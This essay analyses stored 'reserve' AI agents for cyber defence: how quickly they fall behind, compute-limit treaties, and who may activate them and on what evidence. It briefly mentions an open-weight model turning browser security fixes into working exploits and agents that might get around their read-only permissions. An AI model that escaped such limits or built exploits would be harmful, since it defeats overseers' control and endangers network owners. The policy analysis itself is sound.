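An agreement to activate agents on the same day would help two rivals only if their agents were about equally good. A state that had stored its agent two years earlier might face a rival with a much newer and better one. Criminals might also be able to download an agent as good as the state's own. Either problem could defeat the fifth premise of the argument for a reserve, that the reserve keeps its value as technology advances.

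### Going stale

If agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found, an agent stored for m months falls behind the best new agents by a factor of

2^(m ÷ 3.6)

| Time in storage | How far behind | Best new agents' horizon, if the stored agent's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 times | 54 hours |
| 6 months | 3 times | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 2 years | 100 times | 2,700 hours |

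The stored agent keeps the abilities it had when its owner sealed it. It could still cut off a machine sending data to a known hostile address, a job that gets no harder as attackers improve. But it would probably struggle to follow an intrusion that a newer agent had planned over several weeks.

An owner that wanted its agent never to be more than k times behind would have to replace it every

3.6 × log₂(k) months

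The owner would need a new agent more than three times a year to stay within a factor of two, or about every seven months to stay within a factor of four. Each replacement would bring back the hazards of training and testing. After a few replacements, the owner would be running much the same training programme as a company that sells agents, and could hardly claim to have avoided building autonomous AI.

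The owner could instead keep renewing a tool model and convert it only in an emergency. The claim would then be true, but the owner would have a frontier model that could be stolen and would still be competing to train better ones.

Retraining an agent held in reserve might not keep it competitive, because it has no users to provide feedback for training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on such feedback.

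### How long a lead in computing lasts

Suppose the owner trained its agent with R times as much computing as a rival can afford, and that better methods cut the computing needed for the same ability by a factor of g each year. After t years, the rival needs only 1/g^t of the original amount. It catches up when g^t equals R, so the lead lasts

t = ln R ÷ ln g years

If g is 6, a 36-fold lead lasts two years.

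That value of g comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They described a model's capability as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability rises with more computing, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models in each family shared a recipe and differed mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

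This estimate is very uncertain. The three families gave different values of k, and the plausible range for g runs from 1 to 50. Following the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable ones, gave a central estimate of nine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses an older estimate of three.

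| Yearly fall in computing needed (g) | Source of the figure | A 36-fold lead lasts | A 100-fold lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 50 | Top of Ho and colleagues' range | 11 months | 14 months |

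The table assumes that the rival's computing power stays constant. If it also grew 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models, a 36-fold lead would last about 13 months with g at 6.

Anthropic's own account is consistent with a high g, though evidence from one company does not settle the rate. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in December that much of the recent capability gain had come from better algorithms and not only from more computing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

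A small rival may gain less from better methods than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach a modest standard of performance, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one, which takes a larger training run. The paper estimates that all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 reduced the computing needed for small runs by less than 100-fold, whereas earlier research had put the total at 22,000-fold.

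Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slower progress at small scale. From 2019 to 2025, better public data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that this effect barely distorts AI companies' measurements of progress, which they probably make every few months and near their current scale. He may well be right about a rival with a thirty-sixth of the leader's computing power, since that rival is still a large developer. A criminal group has far less computing power and would gain little from better training methods, but it doesn't need to train a model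 if it can download one.

The price of using AI is falling too, for partly different reasons. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and smaller models can lower that price even if nobody trains a new frontier model. At the price of Mythos Preview, an agent running nonstop cost about $1,620 a day. If the price of the same ability fell 13-fold, that agent would cost about $125 a day after a year, and an attacker could run 13 agents for the earlier price of one. A defender would benefit in the same way only if it was also running agents.

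### The lag of open-weight models

The leading open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of benchmarks. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

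Other measures put the lag at anything from three to ten months:

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

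The average gap on Epoch AI's own capabilities index was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The forum study *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag on those with secret questions. One likely explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see.

All these figures compare open-weight models with public closed models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes charts with three unreleased models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The latest, from November, scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the true frontier than the table suggests.

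If METR's trend applied equally to open-weight models, one that was three months behind the best public model would have a little over half its time horizon, and one that was ten months behind would have about a seventh. A frontier agent held in reserve falls behind at the same rate. Once it has been stored for longer than the lag between open-weight and frontier models, its owner would do better to download a current open-weight model.

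### Distillation and recall

Developers can close part of the gap by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. They send the teacher many questions or tasks, collect its answers, and adjust the student to minimise the average of

−ln P(y | x)

where x is a question, y is the teacher's answer, and P is the probability that the student would give that answer. The penalty shrinks as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. Ai2 used a version of this method for its coding agent, with records of a teacher's actions in place of answers.

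Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers and does not require the teacher's weights, so a company that sells access to a model also gives imitators training data. The company can close suspicious accounts, but only after they have collected some answers. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of g because the student's compute total does not include the compute used to train the teacher. A rival with a good teacher could therefore catch up sooner than the formula suggests.

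Rivals can't distil a stored agent, because it gives them no outputs to train on. But they can distil someone else's public model instead, so secrecy protects whatever is special about the owner's agent but not its general level of ability.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot even cut off users by closing their accounts. If Moonshot regretted releasing Kimi, it could take down its own download page, but it could not delete the copies on other people's computers or force their owners to install a safer version.

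Moonshot seems to have recognised this. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), it reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. That is a sensible precaution, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can train the model further and might restore some of that ability.

Running Kimi means holding about three trillion parameters in memory. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes, the memory of 19 H100s, a widely used AI chip. At the treaty draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, those chips would cost nearly $600,000. Few hobbyists could afford that, but a state or the thieves who robbed Binance could.

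### A pause defined by breakout time

One response to this erosion is to limit how close anyone may come to a dangerous system. A proposal published in September 2026, ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, would base a pause on breakout time, a measure also used in the 2015 Iran deal. Here, breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the most capable permitted AI to a gravely dangerous one. The pause would aim to keep this at two to three years. The proposal counts an AI as gravely dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks.

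The author wants such a long period partly because the estimates are so poor. If an estimated three years turned out to be one, governments would still have time to react, but an estimated one year might turn out to be four months. AI progress also speeds up further progress, so the last fifth of the way to danger could take less time than the fifth before it.

The pause would limit both the capability of models and the number of chips that anyone may hold. A stricter chip limit could compensate for permitting a more capable model. The authority running the pause could also tighten both limits later. It might order the most capable permitted model destroyed if somebody leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient. If somebody released an open-weight model above the capability limit, the authority would lower the chip limit instead.

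Those cuts might have to be severe. Suppose that the breakout time is three years, all of it spent on training, and that methods improve sixfold in a year despite a ban on research. The breakout time would then fall to six months unless the authority removed five-sixths of the chips.

In September, the author thought that self-improving AI was only one or two years away and that a pause would therefore have to begin by destroying the weights of existing models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Less than two months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. Destroying Fable 5.1's weights would now achieve much less, and a pause would have to rely more on controlling chips.

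### The limits in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China set fixed limits on computing. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and the halt might last for decades.

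The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which is strict by current standards. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10^26, a hundred times that limit, and DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the limit. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would make up for a 100-fold cut in computing power in 4.2 years. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take 2.6 years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues warn that without those restrictions, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

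The limit of 16 chips looks adequate for now. If each H100 performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But they would reach 10^22 in 18 days, so a secret project could exceed the lower limit without approval.

News of how little compute Anthropic uses has made some people doubt agreements of this kind. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for plans that rely on monitoring compute. Another participant replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may be among those that used more than 10^26 operations. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 operations, according to IT之家.

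Limits can also be based on measures other than the number of operations. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that this measure misses gains from reinforcement learning. Those gains could be large. For example, Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as its predecessor and improved it mainly with more reinforcement learning.

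### Whether either plan would allow a national reserve

The breakout-time pause is meant to keep everyone years away from dangerous AI, so it conflicts with a strong reserve that its owner could activate within weeks. A state could still store agents below the permitted level. These might be good enough if every rival obeyed the same limit, but a rival that had cheated for a year would outmatch them.

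The draft treaty is more permissive because it would let people go on using existing AI on monitored chips. A state could probably keep an agent it had trained before the treaty, along with the 20,000 chips needed to run 100,000 copies, but it could not train a much stronger one. The agent's age would matter less, because rivals that obeyed the treaty would be held at the same level.

A state might even be able to convert an existing tool model into an agent. At the same round rate per chip, the 40 GPU-days that Ai2 used to train its coding agent come to about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, well below the level that needs approval. If inspectors counted only the new training, a limit on computing would do little by itself to stop the conversion, though the research ban might still forbid the method.

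The reasoning behind the treaty counts against a very capable reserve. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because once one exists, inspectors would have to control how people run it as well as what they train. They also worry about AI that can do much of the work of AI research. A state with such an AI in its reserve could use it to find better training methods to make up for the limit on chips.

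They concede that leaving existing chips in place might make breakout too quick. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would be safer, but it would destroy the most durable part of a reserve.

### Chips that keep their value

A large stock of computing power loses value more slowly than a finished agent, because its owner can run new methods on old chips. The formula for catching up assumes that the leader doesn't improve its methods. If the leader and the rival both adopt every improvement, the leader still has R times the rival's computing power.

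It may even gain more from the improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a sudden leap in algorithms would not bring unlimited progress until developers had enough computing power to exploit it. Gundlach and colleagues similarly expect large developers to benefit more than small ones.

But a reserve made up only of chips would be slow to use. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 20,000 chips would need nearly five months to train a model with 10^26 operations, or two weeks to train one with 10^25. The owner would then have to test the model and connect it. The model would not be out of date, but it would be ready too late to stop a fast attack.

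Downloading an open-weight model avoids most of that delay, which supports a more hopeful view of diffusion. A small hospital that would not have been invited into Project Glasswing can use one to look for flaws in its own software. It can run the model without sending patients' records to a supplier, and no foreign government can cut off its access.

Attackers can download the same model and may be able to use it sooner. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, it turned fixes into working attacks. The fixes revealed where the flaws were, and users could do nothing until the update arrived.

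Scher and colleagues accept that defenders might eventually secure all critical software, but expect a dangerous period first. They also doubt that every threat has an affordable defence, and suggest that biological weapons may be one that doesn't. Diffusion probably helps defenders most when their organisations can repair their own systems quickly.

The most durable reserve would therefore combine chips, trained staff and prepared networks with whatever model was best when the owner needed it. The owner would have to keep testing new models on a replica of its network, but others could train them. It would then depend on other developers continuing to build and release the kind of system it had chosen not to build.

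## Who may activate a reserve, and on what evidence

A government that planned to use another developer's model in an emergency would need the developer's cooperation, or a legal way to proceed without it, and a rule for deciding whether the emergency had begun. The sixth premise of the argument for a reserve is that activation stays under legitimate control. Any rule meant to ensure this must specify who decides, what evidence they need, how many agents they activate and with what powers, and how they switch the agents off. Governments already have such rules for autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons, wars and epidemics.

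### The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

The closest existing rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before they enter service. A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, its missions or the countermeasures it is likely to face change substantially. A stored weapon updated to meet a new kind of attack might therefore have to repeat the whole process.

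Defensive weapons are exempt if they protect a base, vehicle or ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks, target objects rather than people, and have an operator supervising them. Guns like Phalanx meet these conditions.

Breaking Defense reports that the deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". It inferred from a Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet gone through the review, either because none had needed to or because officials had granted waivers. A later law, summarised in the AGORA database, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, so Congress might not learn of a waiver until after an attack by fast agents had ended.

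The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive requires training that teaches operators and commanders a weapon's limits in realistic conditions. They could hardly learn those limits from an agent that nobody had run. But the directive doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't require senior review of an agent that defended a power company's network. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition that would include any software able to select targets and direct force without an operator.

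On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns about a hasty revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December.

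A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop". The 2023 text sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might meet by setting limits before the weapon starts.

It is also unclear how much Congress will shape the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners will consult Congress about the powers it needs. According to their memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation follows.

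### Faster and slower ways to decide

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers check that the order is authentic, but nobody else has to agree with it. The president decides alone to save time, since a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour.

From the early 1960s the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links. Soldiers guarding a bomb in Europe could not arm it without a code from their superiors. This prevented unauthorised use, but it also meant that the weapon could not be used if the code never arrived.

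President Eisenhower had dealt with the opposite danger in the late 1950s by authorising some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. This meant an enemy couldn't prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. But in 1961 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

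For conventional wars, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 lets the president send forces into hostilities before Congress consents. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw the forces after 60 days unless Congress approves the operation or extends the deadline. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past the deadline, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because it involved no ground troops and little risk of American casualties. A president could make the same argument about an operation by software agents.

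Public-health law is more permissive still. The US health secretary can declare an emergency without asking Congress, and can renew it every 90 days.

| Model | What it gains in speed | What it loses in control |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review of weapons | Little, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | A waiver removes most of the checks |
| Presidential launch authority | A decision within minutes | Nobody can veto a bad order |
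| Coded locks | Nothing; they add a step | Nothing; they prevent unauthorised use |
| Advance delegation | Commanders can act if they can't reach the president | The president may not know that a war has begun |
| War powers | The president can act at once | Congress judges an operation already under way |
| Health emergency | One official can declare it | Renewal can become routine |

An AI reserve could have something like a coded lock. Its owner could encrypt the agent's weights and split the key into three parts, any two of which would unlock the file. Suppose each of three officials has a 90 percent chance of answering within an hour and a 5 percent chance of approving an activation that should not happen. If they answer and judge independently, the possible rules compare as follows:

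| Rule | Chance that enough officials answer within an hour | Chance that they approve a wrongful activation, if all answer |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90 percent | 5 percent |
| Both of two | 81 percent | 0.25 percent |
| Any two of three | 97 percent | 0.7 percent |

The two-of-three rule is faster and safer than relying on one person. But unlike a warhead, whose lock stays inside it, an unlocked file can be copied, and the copies would have no lock.

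### How often an alarm would be real

Officials also need a reason to use their keys. Suppose that one month in 1,000 brings a real attack, and that an alarm catches 95 percent of attacks but also sounds in 1 percent of quiet months. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

P(attack | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9 percent

In 100,000 months, the alarm would sound for 95 of the 100 attacks and in 999 quiet months. An owner that activated its agents at every alarm would be wrong more than ten times for each time it was right. Although the alarm is quite accurate, most of its warnings are false because attacks are so rare.

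A second alarm helps a great deal if it works equally well and fails for unrelated reasons. When both sound, the chance of a real attack is

(0.001 × 0.95²) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95² + 0.999 × 0.01²) ≈ 90 percent

Waiting for both signals means that the owner responds to 90 percent of attacks instead of 95 percent, and responds later. If checking the second signal takes two days, the ten-day response in the earlier example of the timing condition becomes twelve days. An eight-day response would have beaten the Binance thieves by only one day, so adding a two-day check would have let them finish.

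The two alarms also have to be independent. If a fifth of the first alarm's false warnings also set off the second, perhaps because both rely on the same logs, the chance that an attack is real when both go off falls from 90 percent to 31 percent. A report from engineers at a power station would be a better second signal than another program reading the same network data.

Separate evidence has helped officers identify false nuclear alarms. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, partly because he thought a real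 attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. He was right, but a different officer might have passed the warning on.

### How much to activate

Activating on a 9 percent chance may be reasonable if a mistake does little harm. The owner should activate if

P × L > (1 − P) × C

where P is the chance that the attack is real, L is the loss that the agents would prevent, and C is the harm from activating them by mistake. If C is a tenth of L, P has to exceed 1/11, or 9.1 percent, and the single alarm, at 8.7 percent, is just too weak. If C is a hundredth of L, a 1 percent chance is enough.

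C includes the damage that the agents might do to the networks they guard and the risk that a rival will activate its own agents in response. The owner can reduce both by activating less. A graduated rule might look like this:

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack | What to activate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9 percent | Agents that can watch the network but not change it | Duty officer |
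| Two independent alarms | 90 percent | Agents that can act on the affected networks for three days | Two of three senior officials |
| Confirmed damage | Nearly certain | Agents on all prepared networks, with weekly renewal | The same officials, who must notify the legislature within 48 hours |

The owner must have tested the limits on the agents beforehand, because an agent that can get around its read-only permission is just as dangerous in the first row as in the third.

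### Which event should trigger activation

An attack in progress is the trigger with the best evidence, because investigators can find malicious software or damaged machines. But it leaves the least time to respond, so an owner will be tempted to choose an earlier trigger, such as proof that a rival has deployed autonomous AI or a report that a rival's AI has reached some level of capability.

| Trigger | Time it gives | How it can mislead |
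|---|---|---|
| Attack in progress | Minutes to months | A fault or a criminal break-in can look like the start of a major attack |
| Rival has deployed agents | Perhaps weeks or months | The agents may be defensive, or may not exist |
| Rival has crossed a capability level | Perhaps months or years | The measurement may be wrong, and the rival may have no plans to attack |

The earlier triggers depend on things outsiders struggle to see. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had, even though inspectors were in the country. Intelligence about a rival's AI model would probably be worse, because the only thing to inspect might be a file.

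An early trigger can also lead to a mistaken activation when the intelligence is right. Suppose a report of deployment has a 90 percent chance of being true, but only one such deployment in ten leads to an attack. The chance of an attack is then 9 percent, no higher than after a single alarm.

If two rivals each plan to activate their reserve when the other deploys autonomous AI, one state's mistaken belief that the other has deployed is enough to activate both reserves. The second state would be responding to a real deployment, and the first would take that response as proof that it had been right. China could already argue that the United States has met this condition, because it pledged in March 2026 to adopt agentic AI rapidly.

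Rivals will also probably cross any capability level chosen as a trigger. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a level set at eight times today's horizon in less than eleven months. The trigger would then work more like a preset date than a warning. The owner would also have no signal for when to switch its agents off, as it would when an attack ends, because a rival doesn't lose a capability it has gained. Ward-Jackson and McBride's triggers for Europe, such as sudden export restrictions, are easier to confirm because they are mostly public acts.

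### When a company owns the model

A company may own the agents that a government wants to activate. In the United States, the government's main tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put orders for national defence ahead of their other work. This should work well for computing time, which cloud companies already sell. It is much less clear that the act could make a developer retrain a model or remove its limits, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a customer that won't accept its usual terms of sale. A president would also struggle to take over the company by order alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

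The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

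The government chose the label, so no court had to decide whether the act could compel a company in this way. The court pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the label treated it as a danger. In August the court ruled that the measures were illegal and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

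A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

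The dispute suggests that a government can more easily punish a company for refusing than make it cooperate. Punishment would be little help during an attack if only that company had a good enough model. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Having other suppliers weakens any one company's veto, but only while their models are comparable.

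A supplier's terms are also a weak check on a government that already has the model. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its policy on the Pentagon's version of Claude and could not directly see how the Pentagon used it. Limits trained into the model are a stronger check. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the Pentagon treated this as a security risk.

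The government has since tried to reduce suppliers' control. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that NSPM-11 calls for contracts that stop companies from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. CSIS goes further and argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones, so that no chief executive can withdraw it.

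These are reasonable precautions for a country that depends on such software in a war. A company that could switch off the agents guarding a power grid would have great influence over the government. But the company is also one of the few outside parties that could refuse an improper order, and the same rules remove that check.

### Abuse by the holder

A leader could invent an attack, or exaggerate a small one, to justify activating the reserve. Agents on the networks of banks, hospitals and telephone companies could read private data about most of the population, and could cut off an opposition party as easily as they could cut off an intruder. The leader would need fewer willing officials than for an ordinary crackdown, because the agents would do much of the work.

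A leader's good intentions at the start are not enough. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may fear that power will change the leader's aims. Citizens have the same reason for caution.

Splitting the key among three officials gives little protection if the president can dismiss all three. It would be safer to give one part to someone the president doesn't appoint, such as a senior judge or an opposition leader, although that person might be harder to reach at night. The agents could also send a record of every action to an office outside the executive. That wouldn't prevent the first abuse, but it would make prolonged abuse harder to hide.

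Courts would probably act too late to prevent a wrongful activation. In April an appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it considered the case. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges would probably be at least as reluctant to switch off agents that the government said were stopping an attack.

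A company that held its own reserve would pose a similar problem and face fewer formal checks. Its executives could activate the agents for commercial advantage, or to spy on a competitor, without asking any public official.

### Standing down

Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions, but people may not want to use them. Suppose the agents have stopped an attack on the electricity grid and then found hundreds of smaller faults. The company's engineers have moved to other work, and nobody can prove that every intruder has gone. An official who switched the agents off would take the blame for the next blackout, but would probably never have to explain leaving them on.

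Emergency powers often last for this reason. The American public-health emergency for Covid-19 lasted from January 2020 to May 2023. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The software also becomes harder to remove once people depend on it. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk with immediate effect but, as Anthropic pointed out in court, required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

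An automatic end date would put the burden on those who wanted to continue. Suppose the agents' permission to act expires every two weeks unless officials renew it. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of approval, the agents have about a 6 percent chance of still running after a year (26 renewals). If each renewal has a 99 percent chance, that figure rises to 77 percent. The end date matters less than whether officials ever refuse. Officials are more likely to refuse if they did not order the activation themselves, and if the network's owner has kept enough trained staff to manage without the agents.

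Attackers who knew the withdrawal date could wait for it. The owner might do better to withdraw the agents from a few networks at a time, on dates it kept secret, and see whether intrusions increased before withdrawing the rest. Afterwards it would have to find and delete the working copies and replace any passwords and keys the agents had used.
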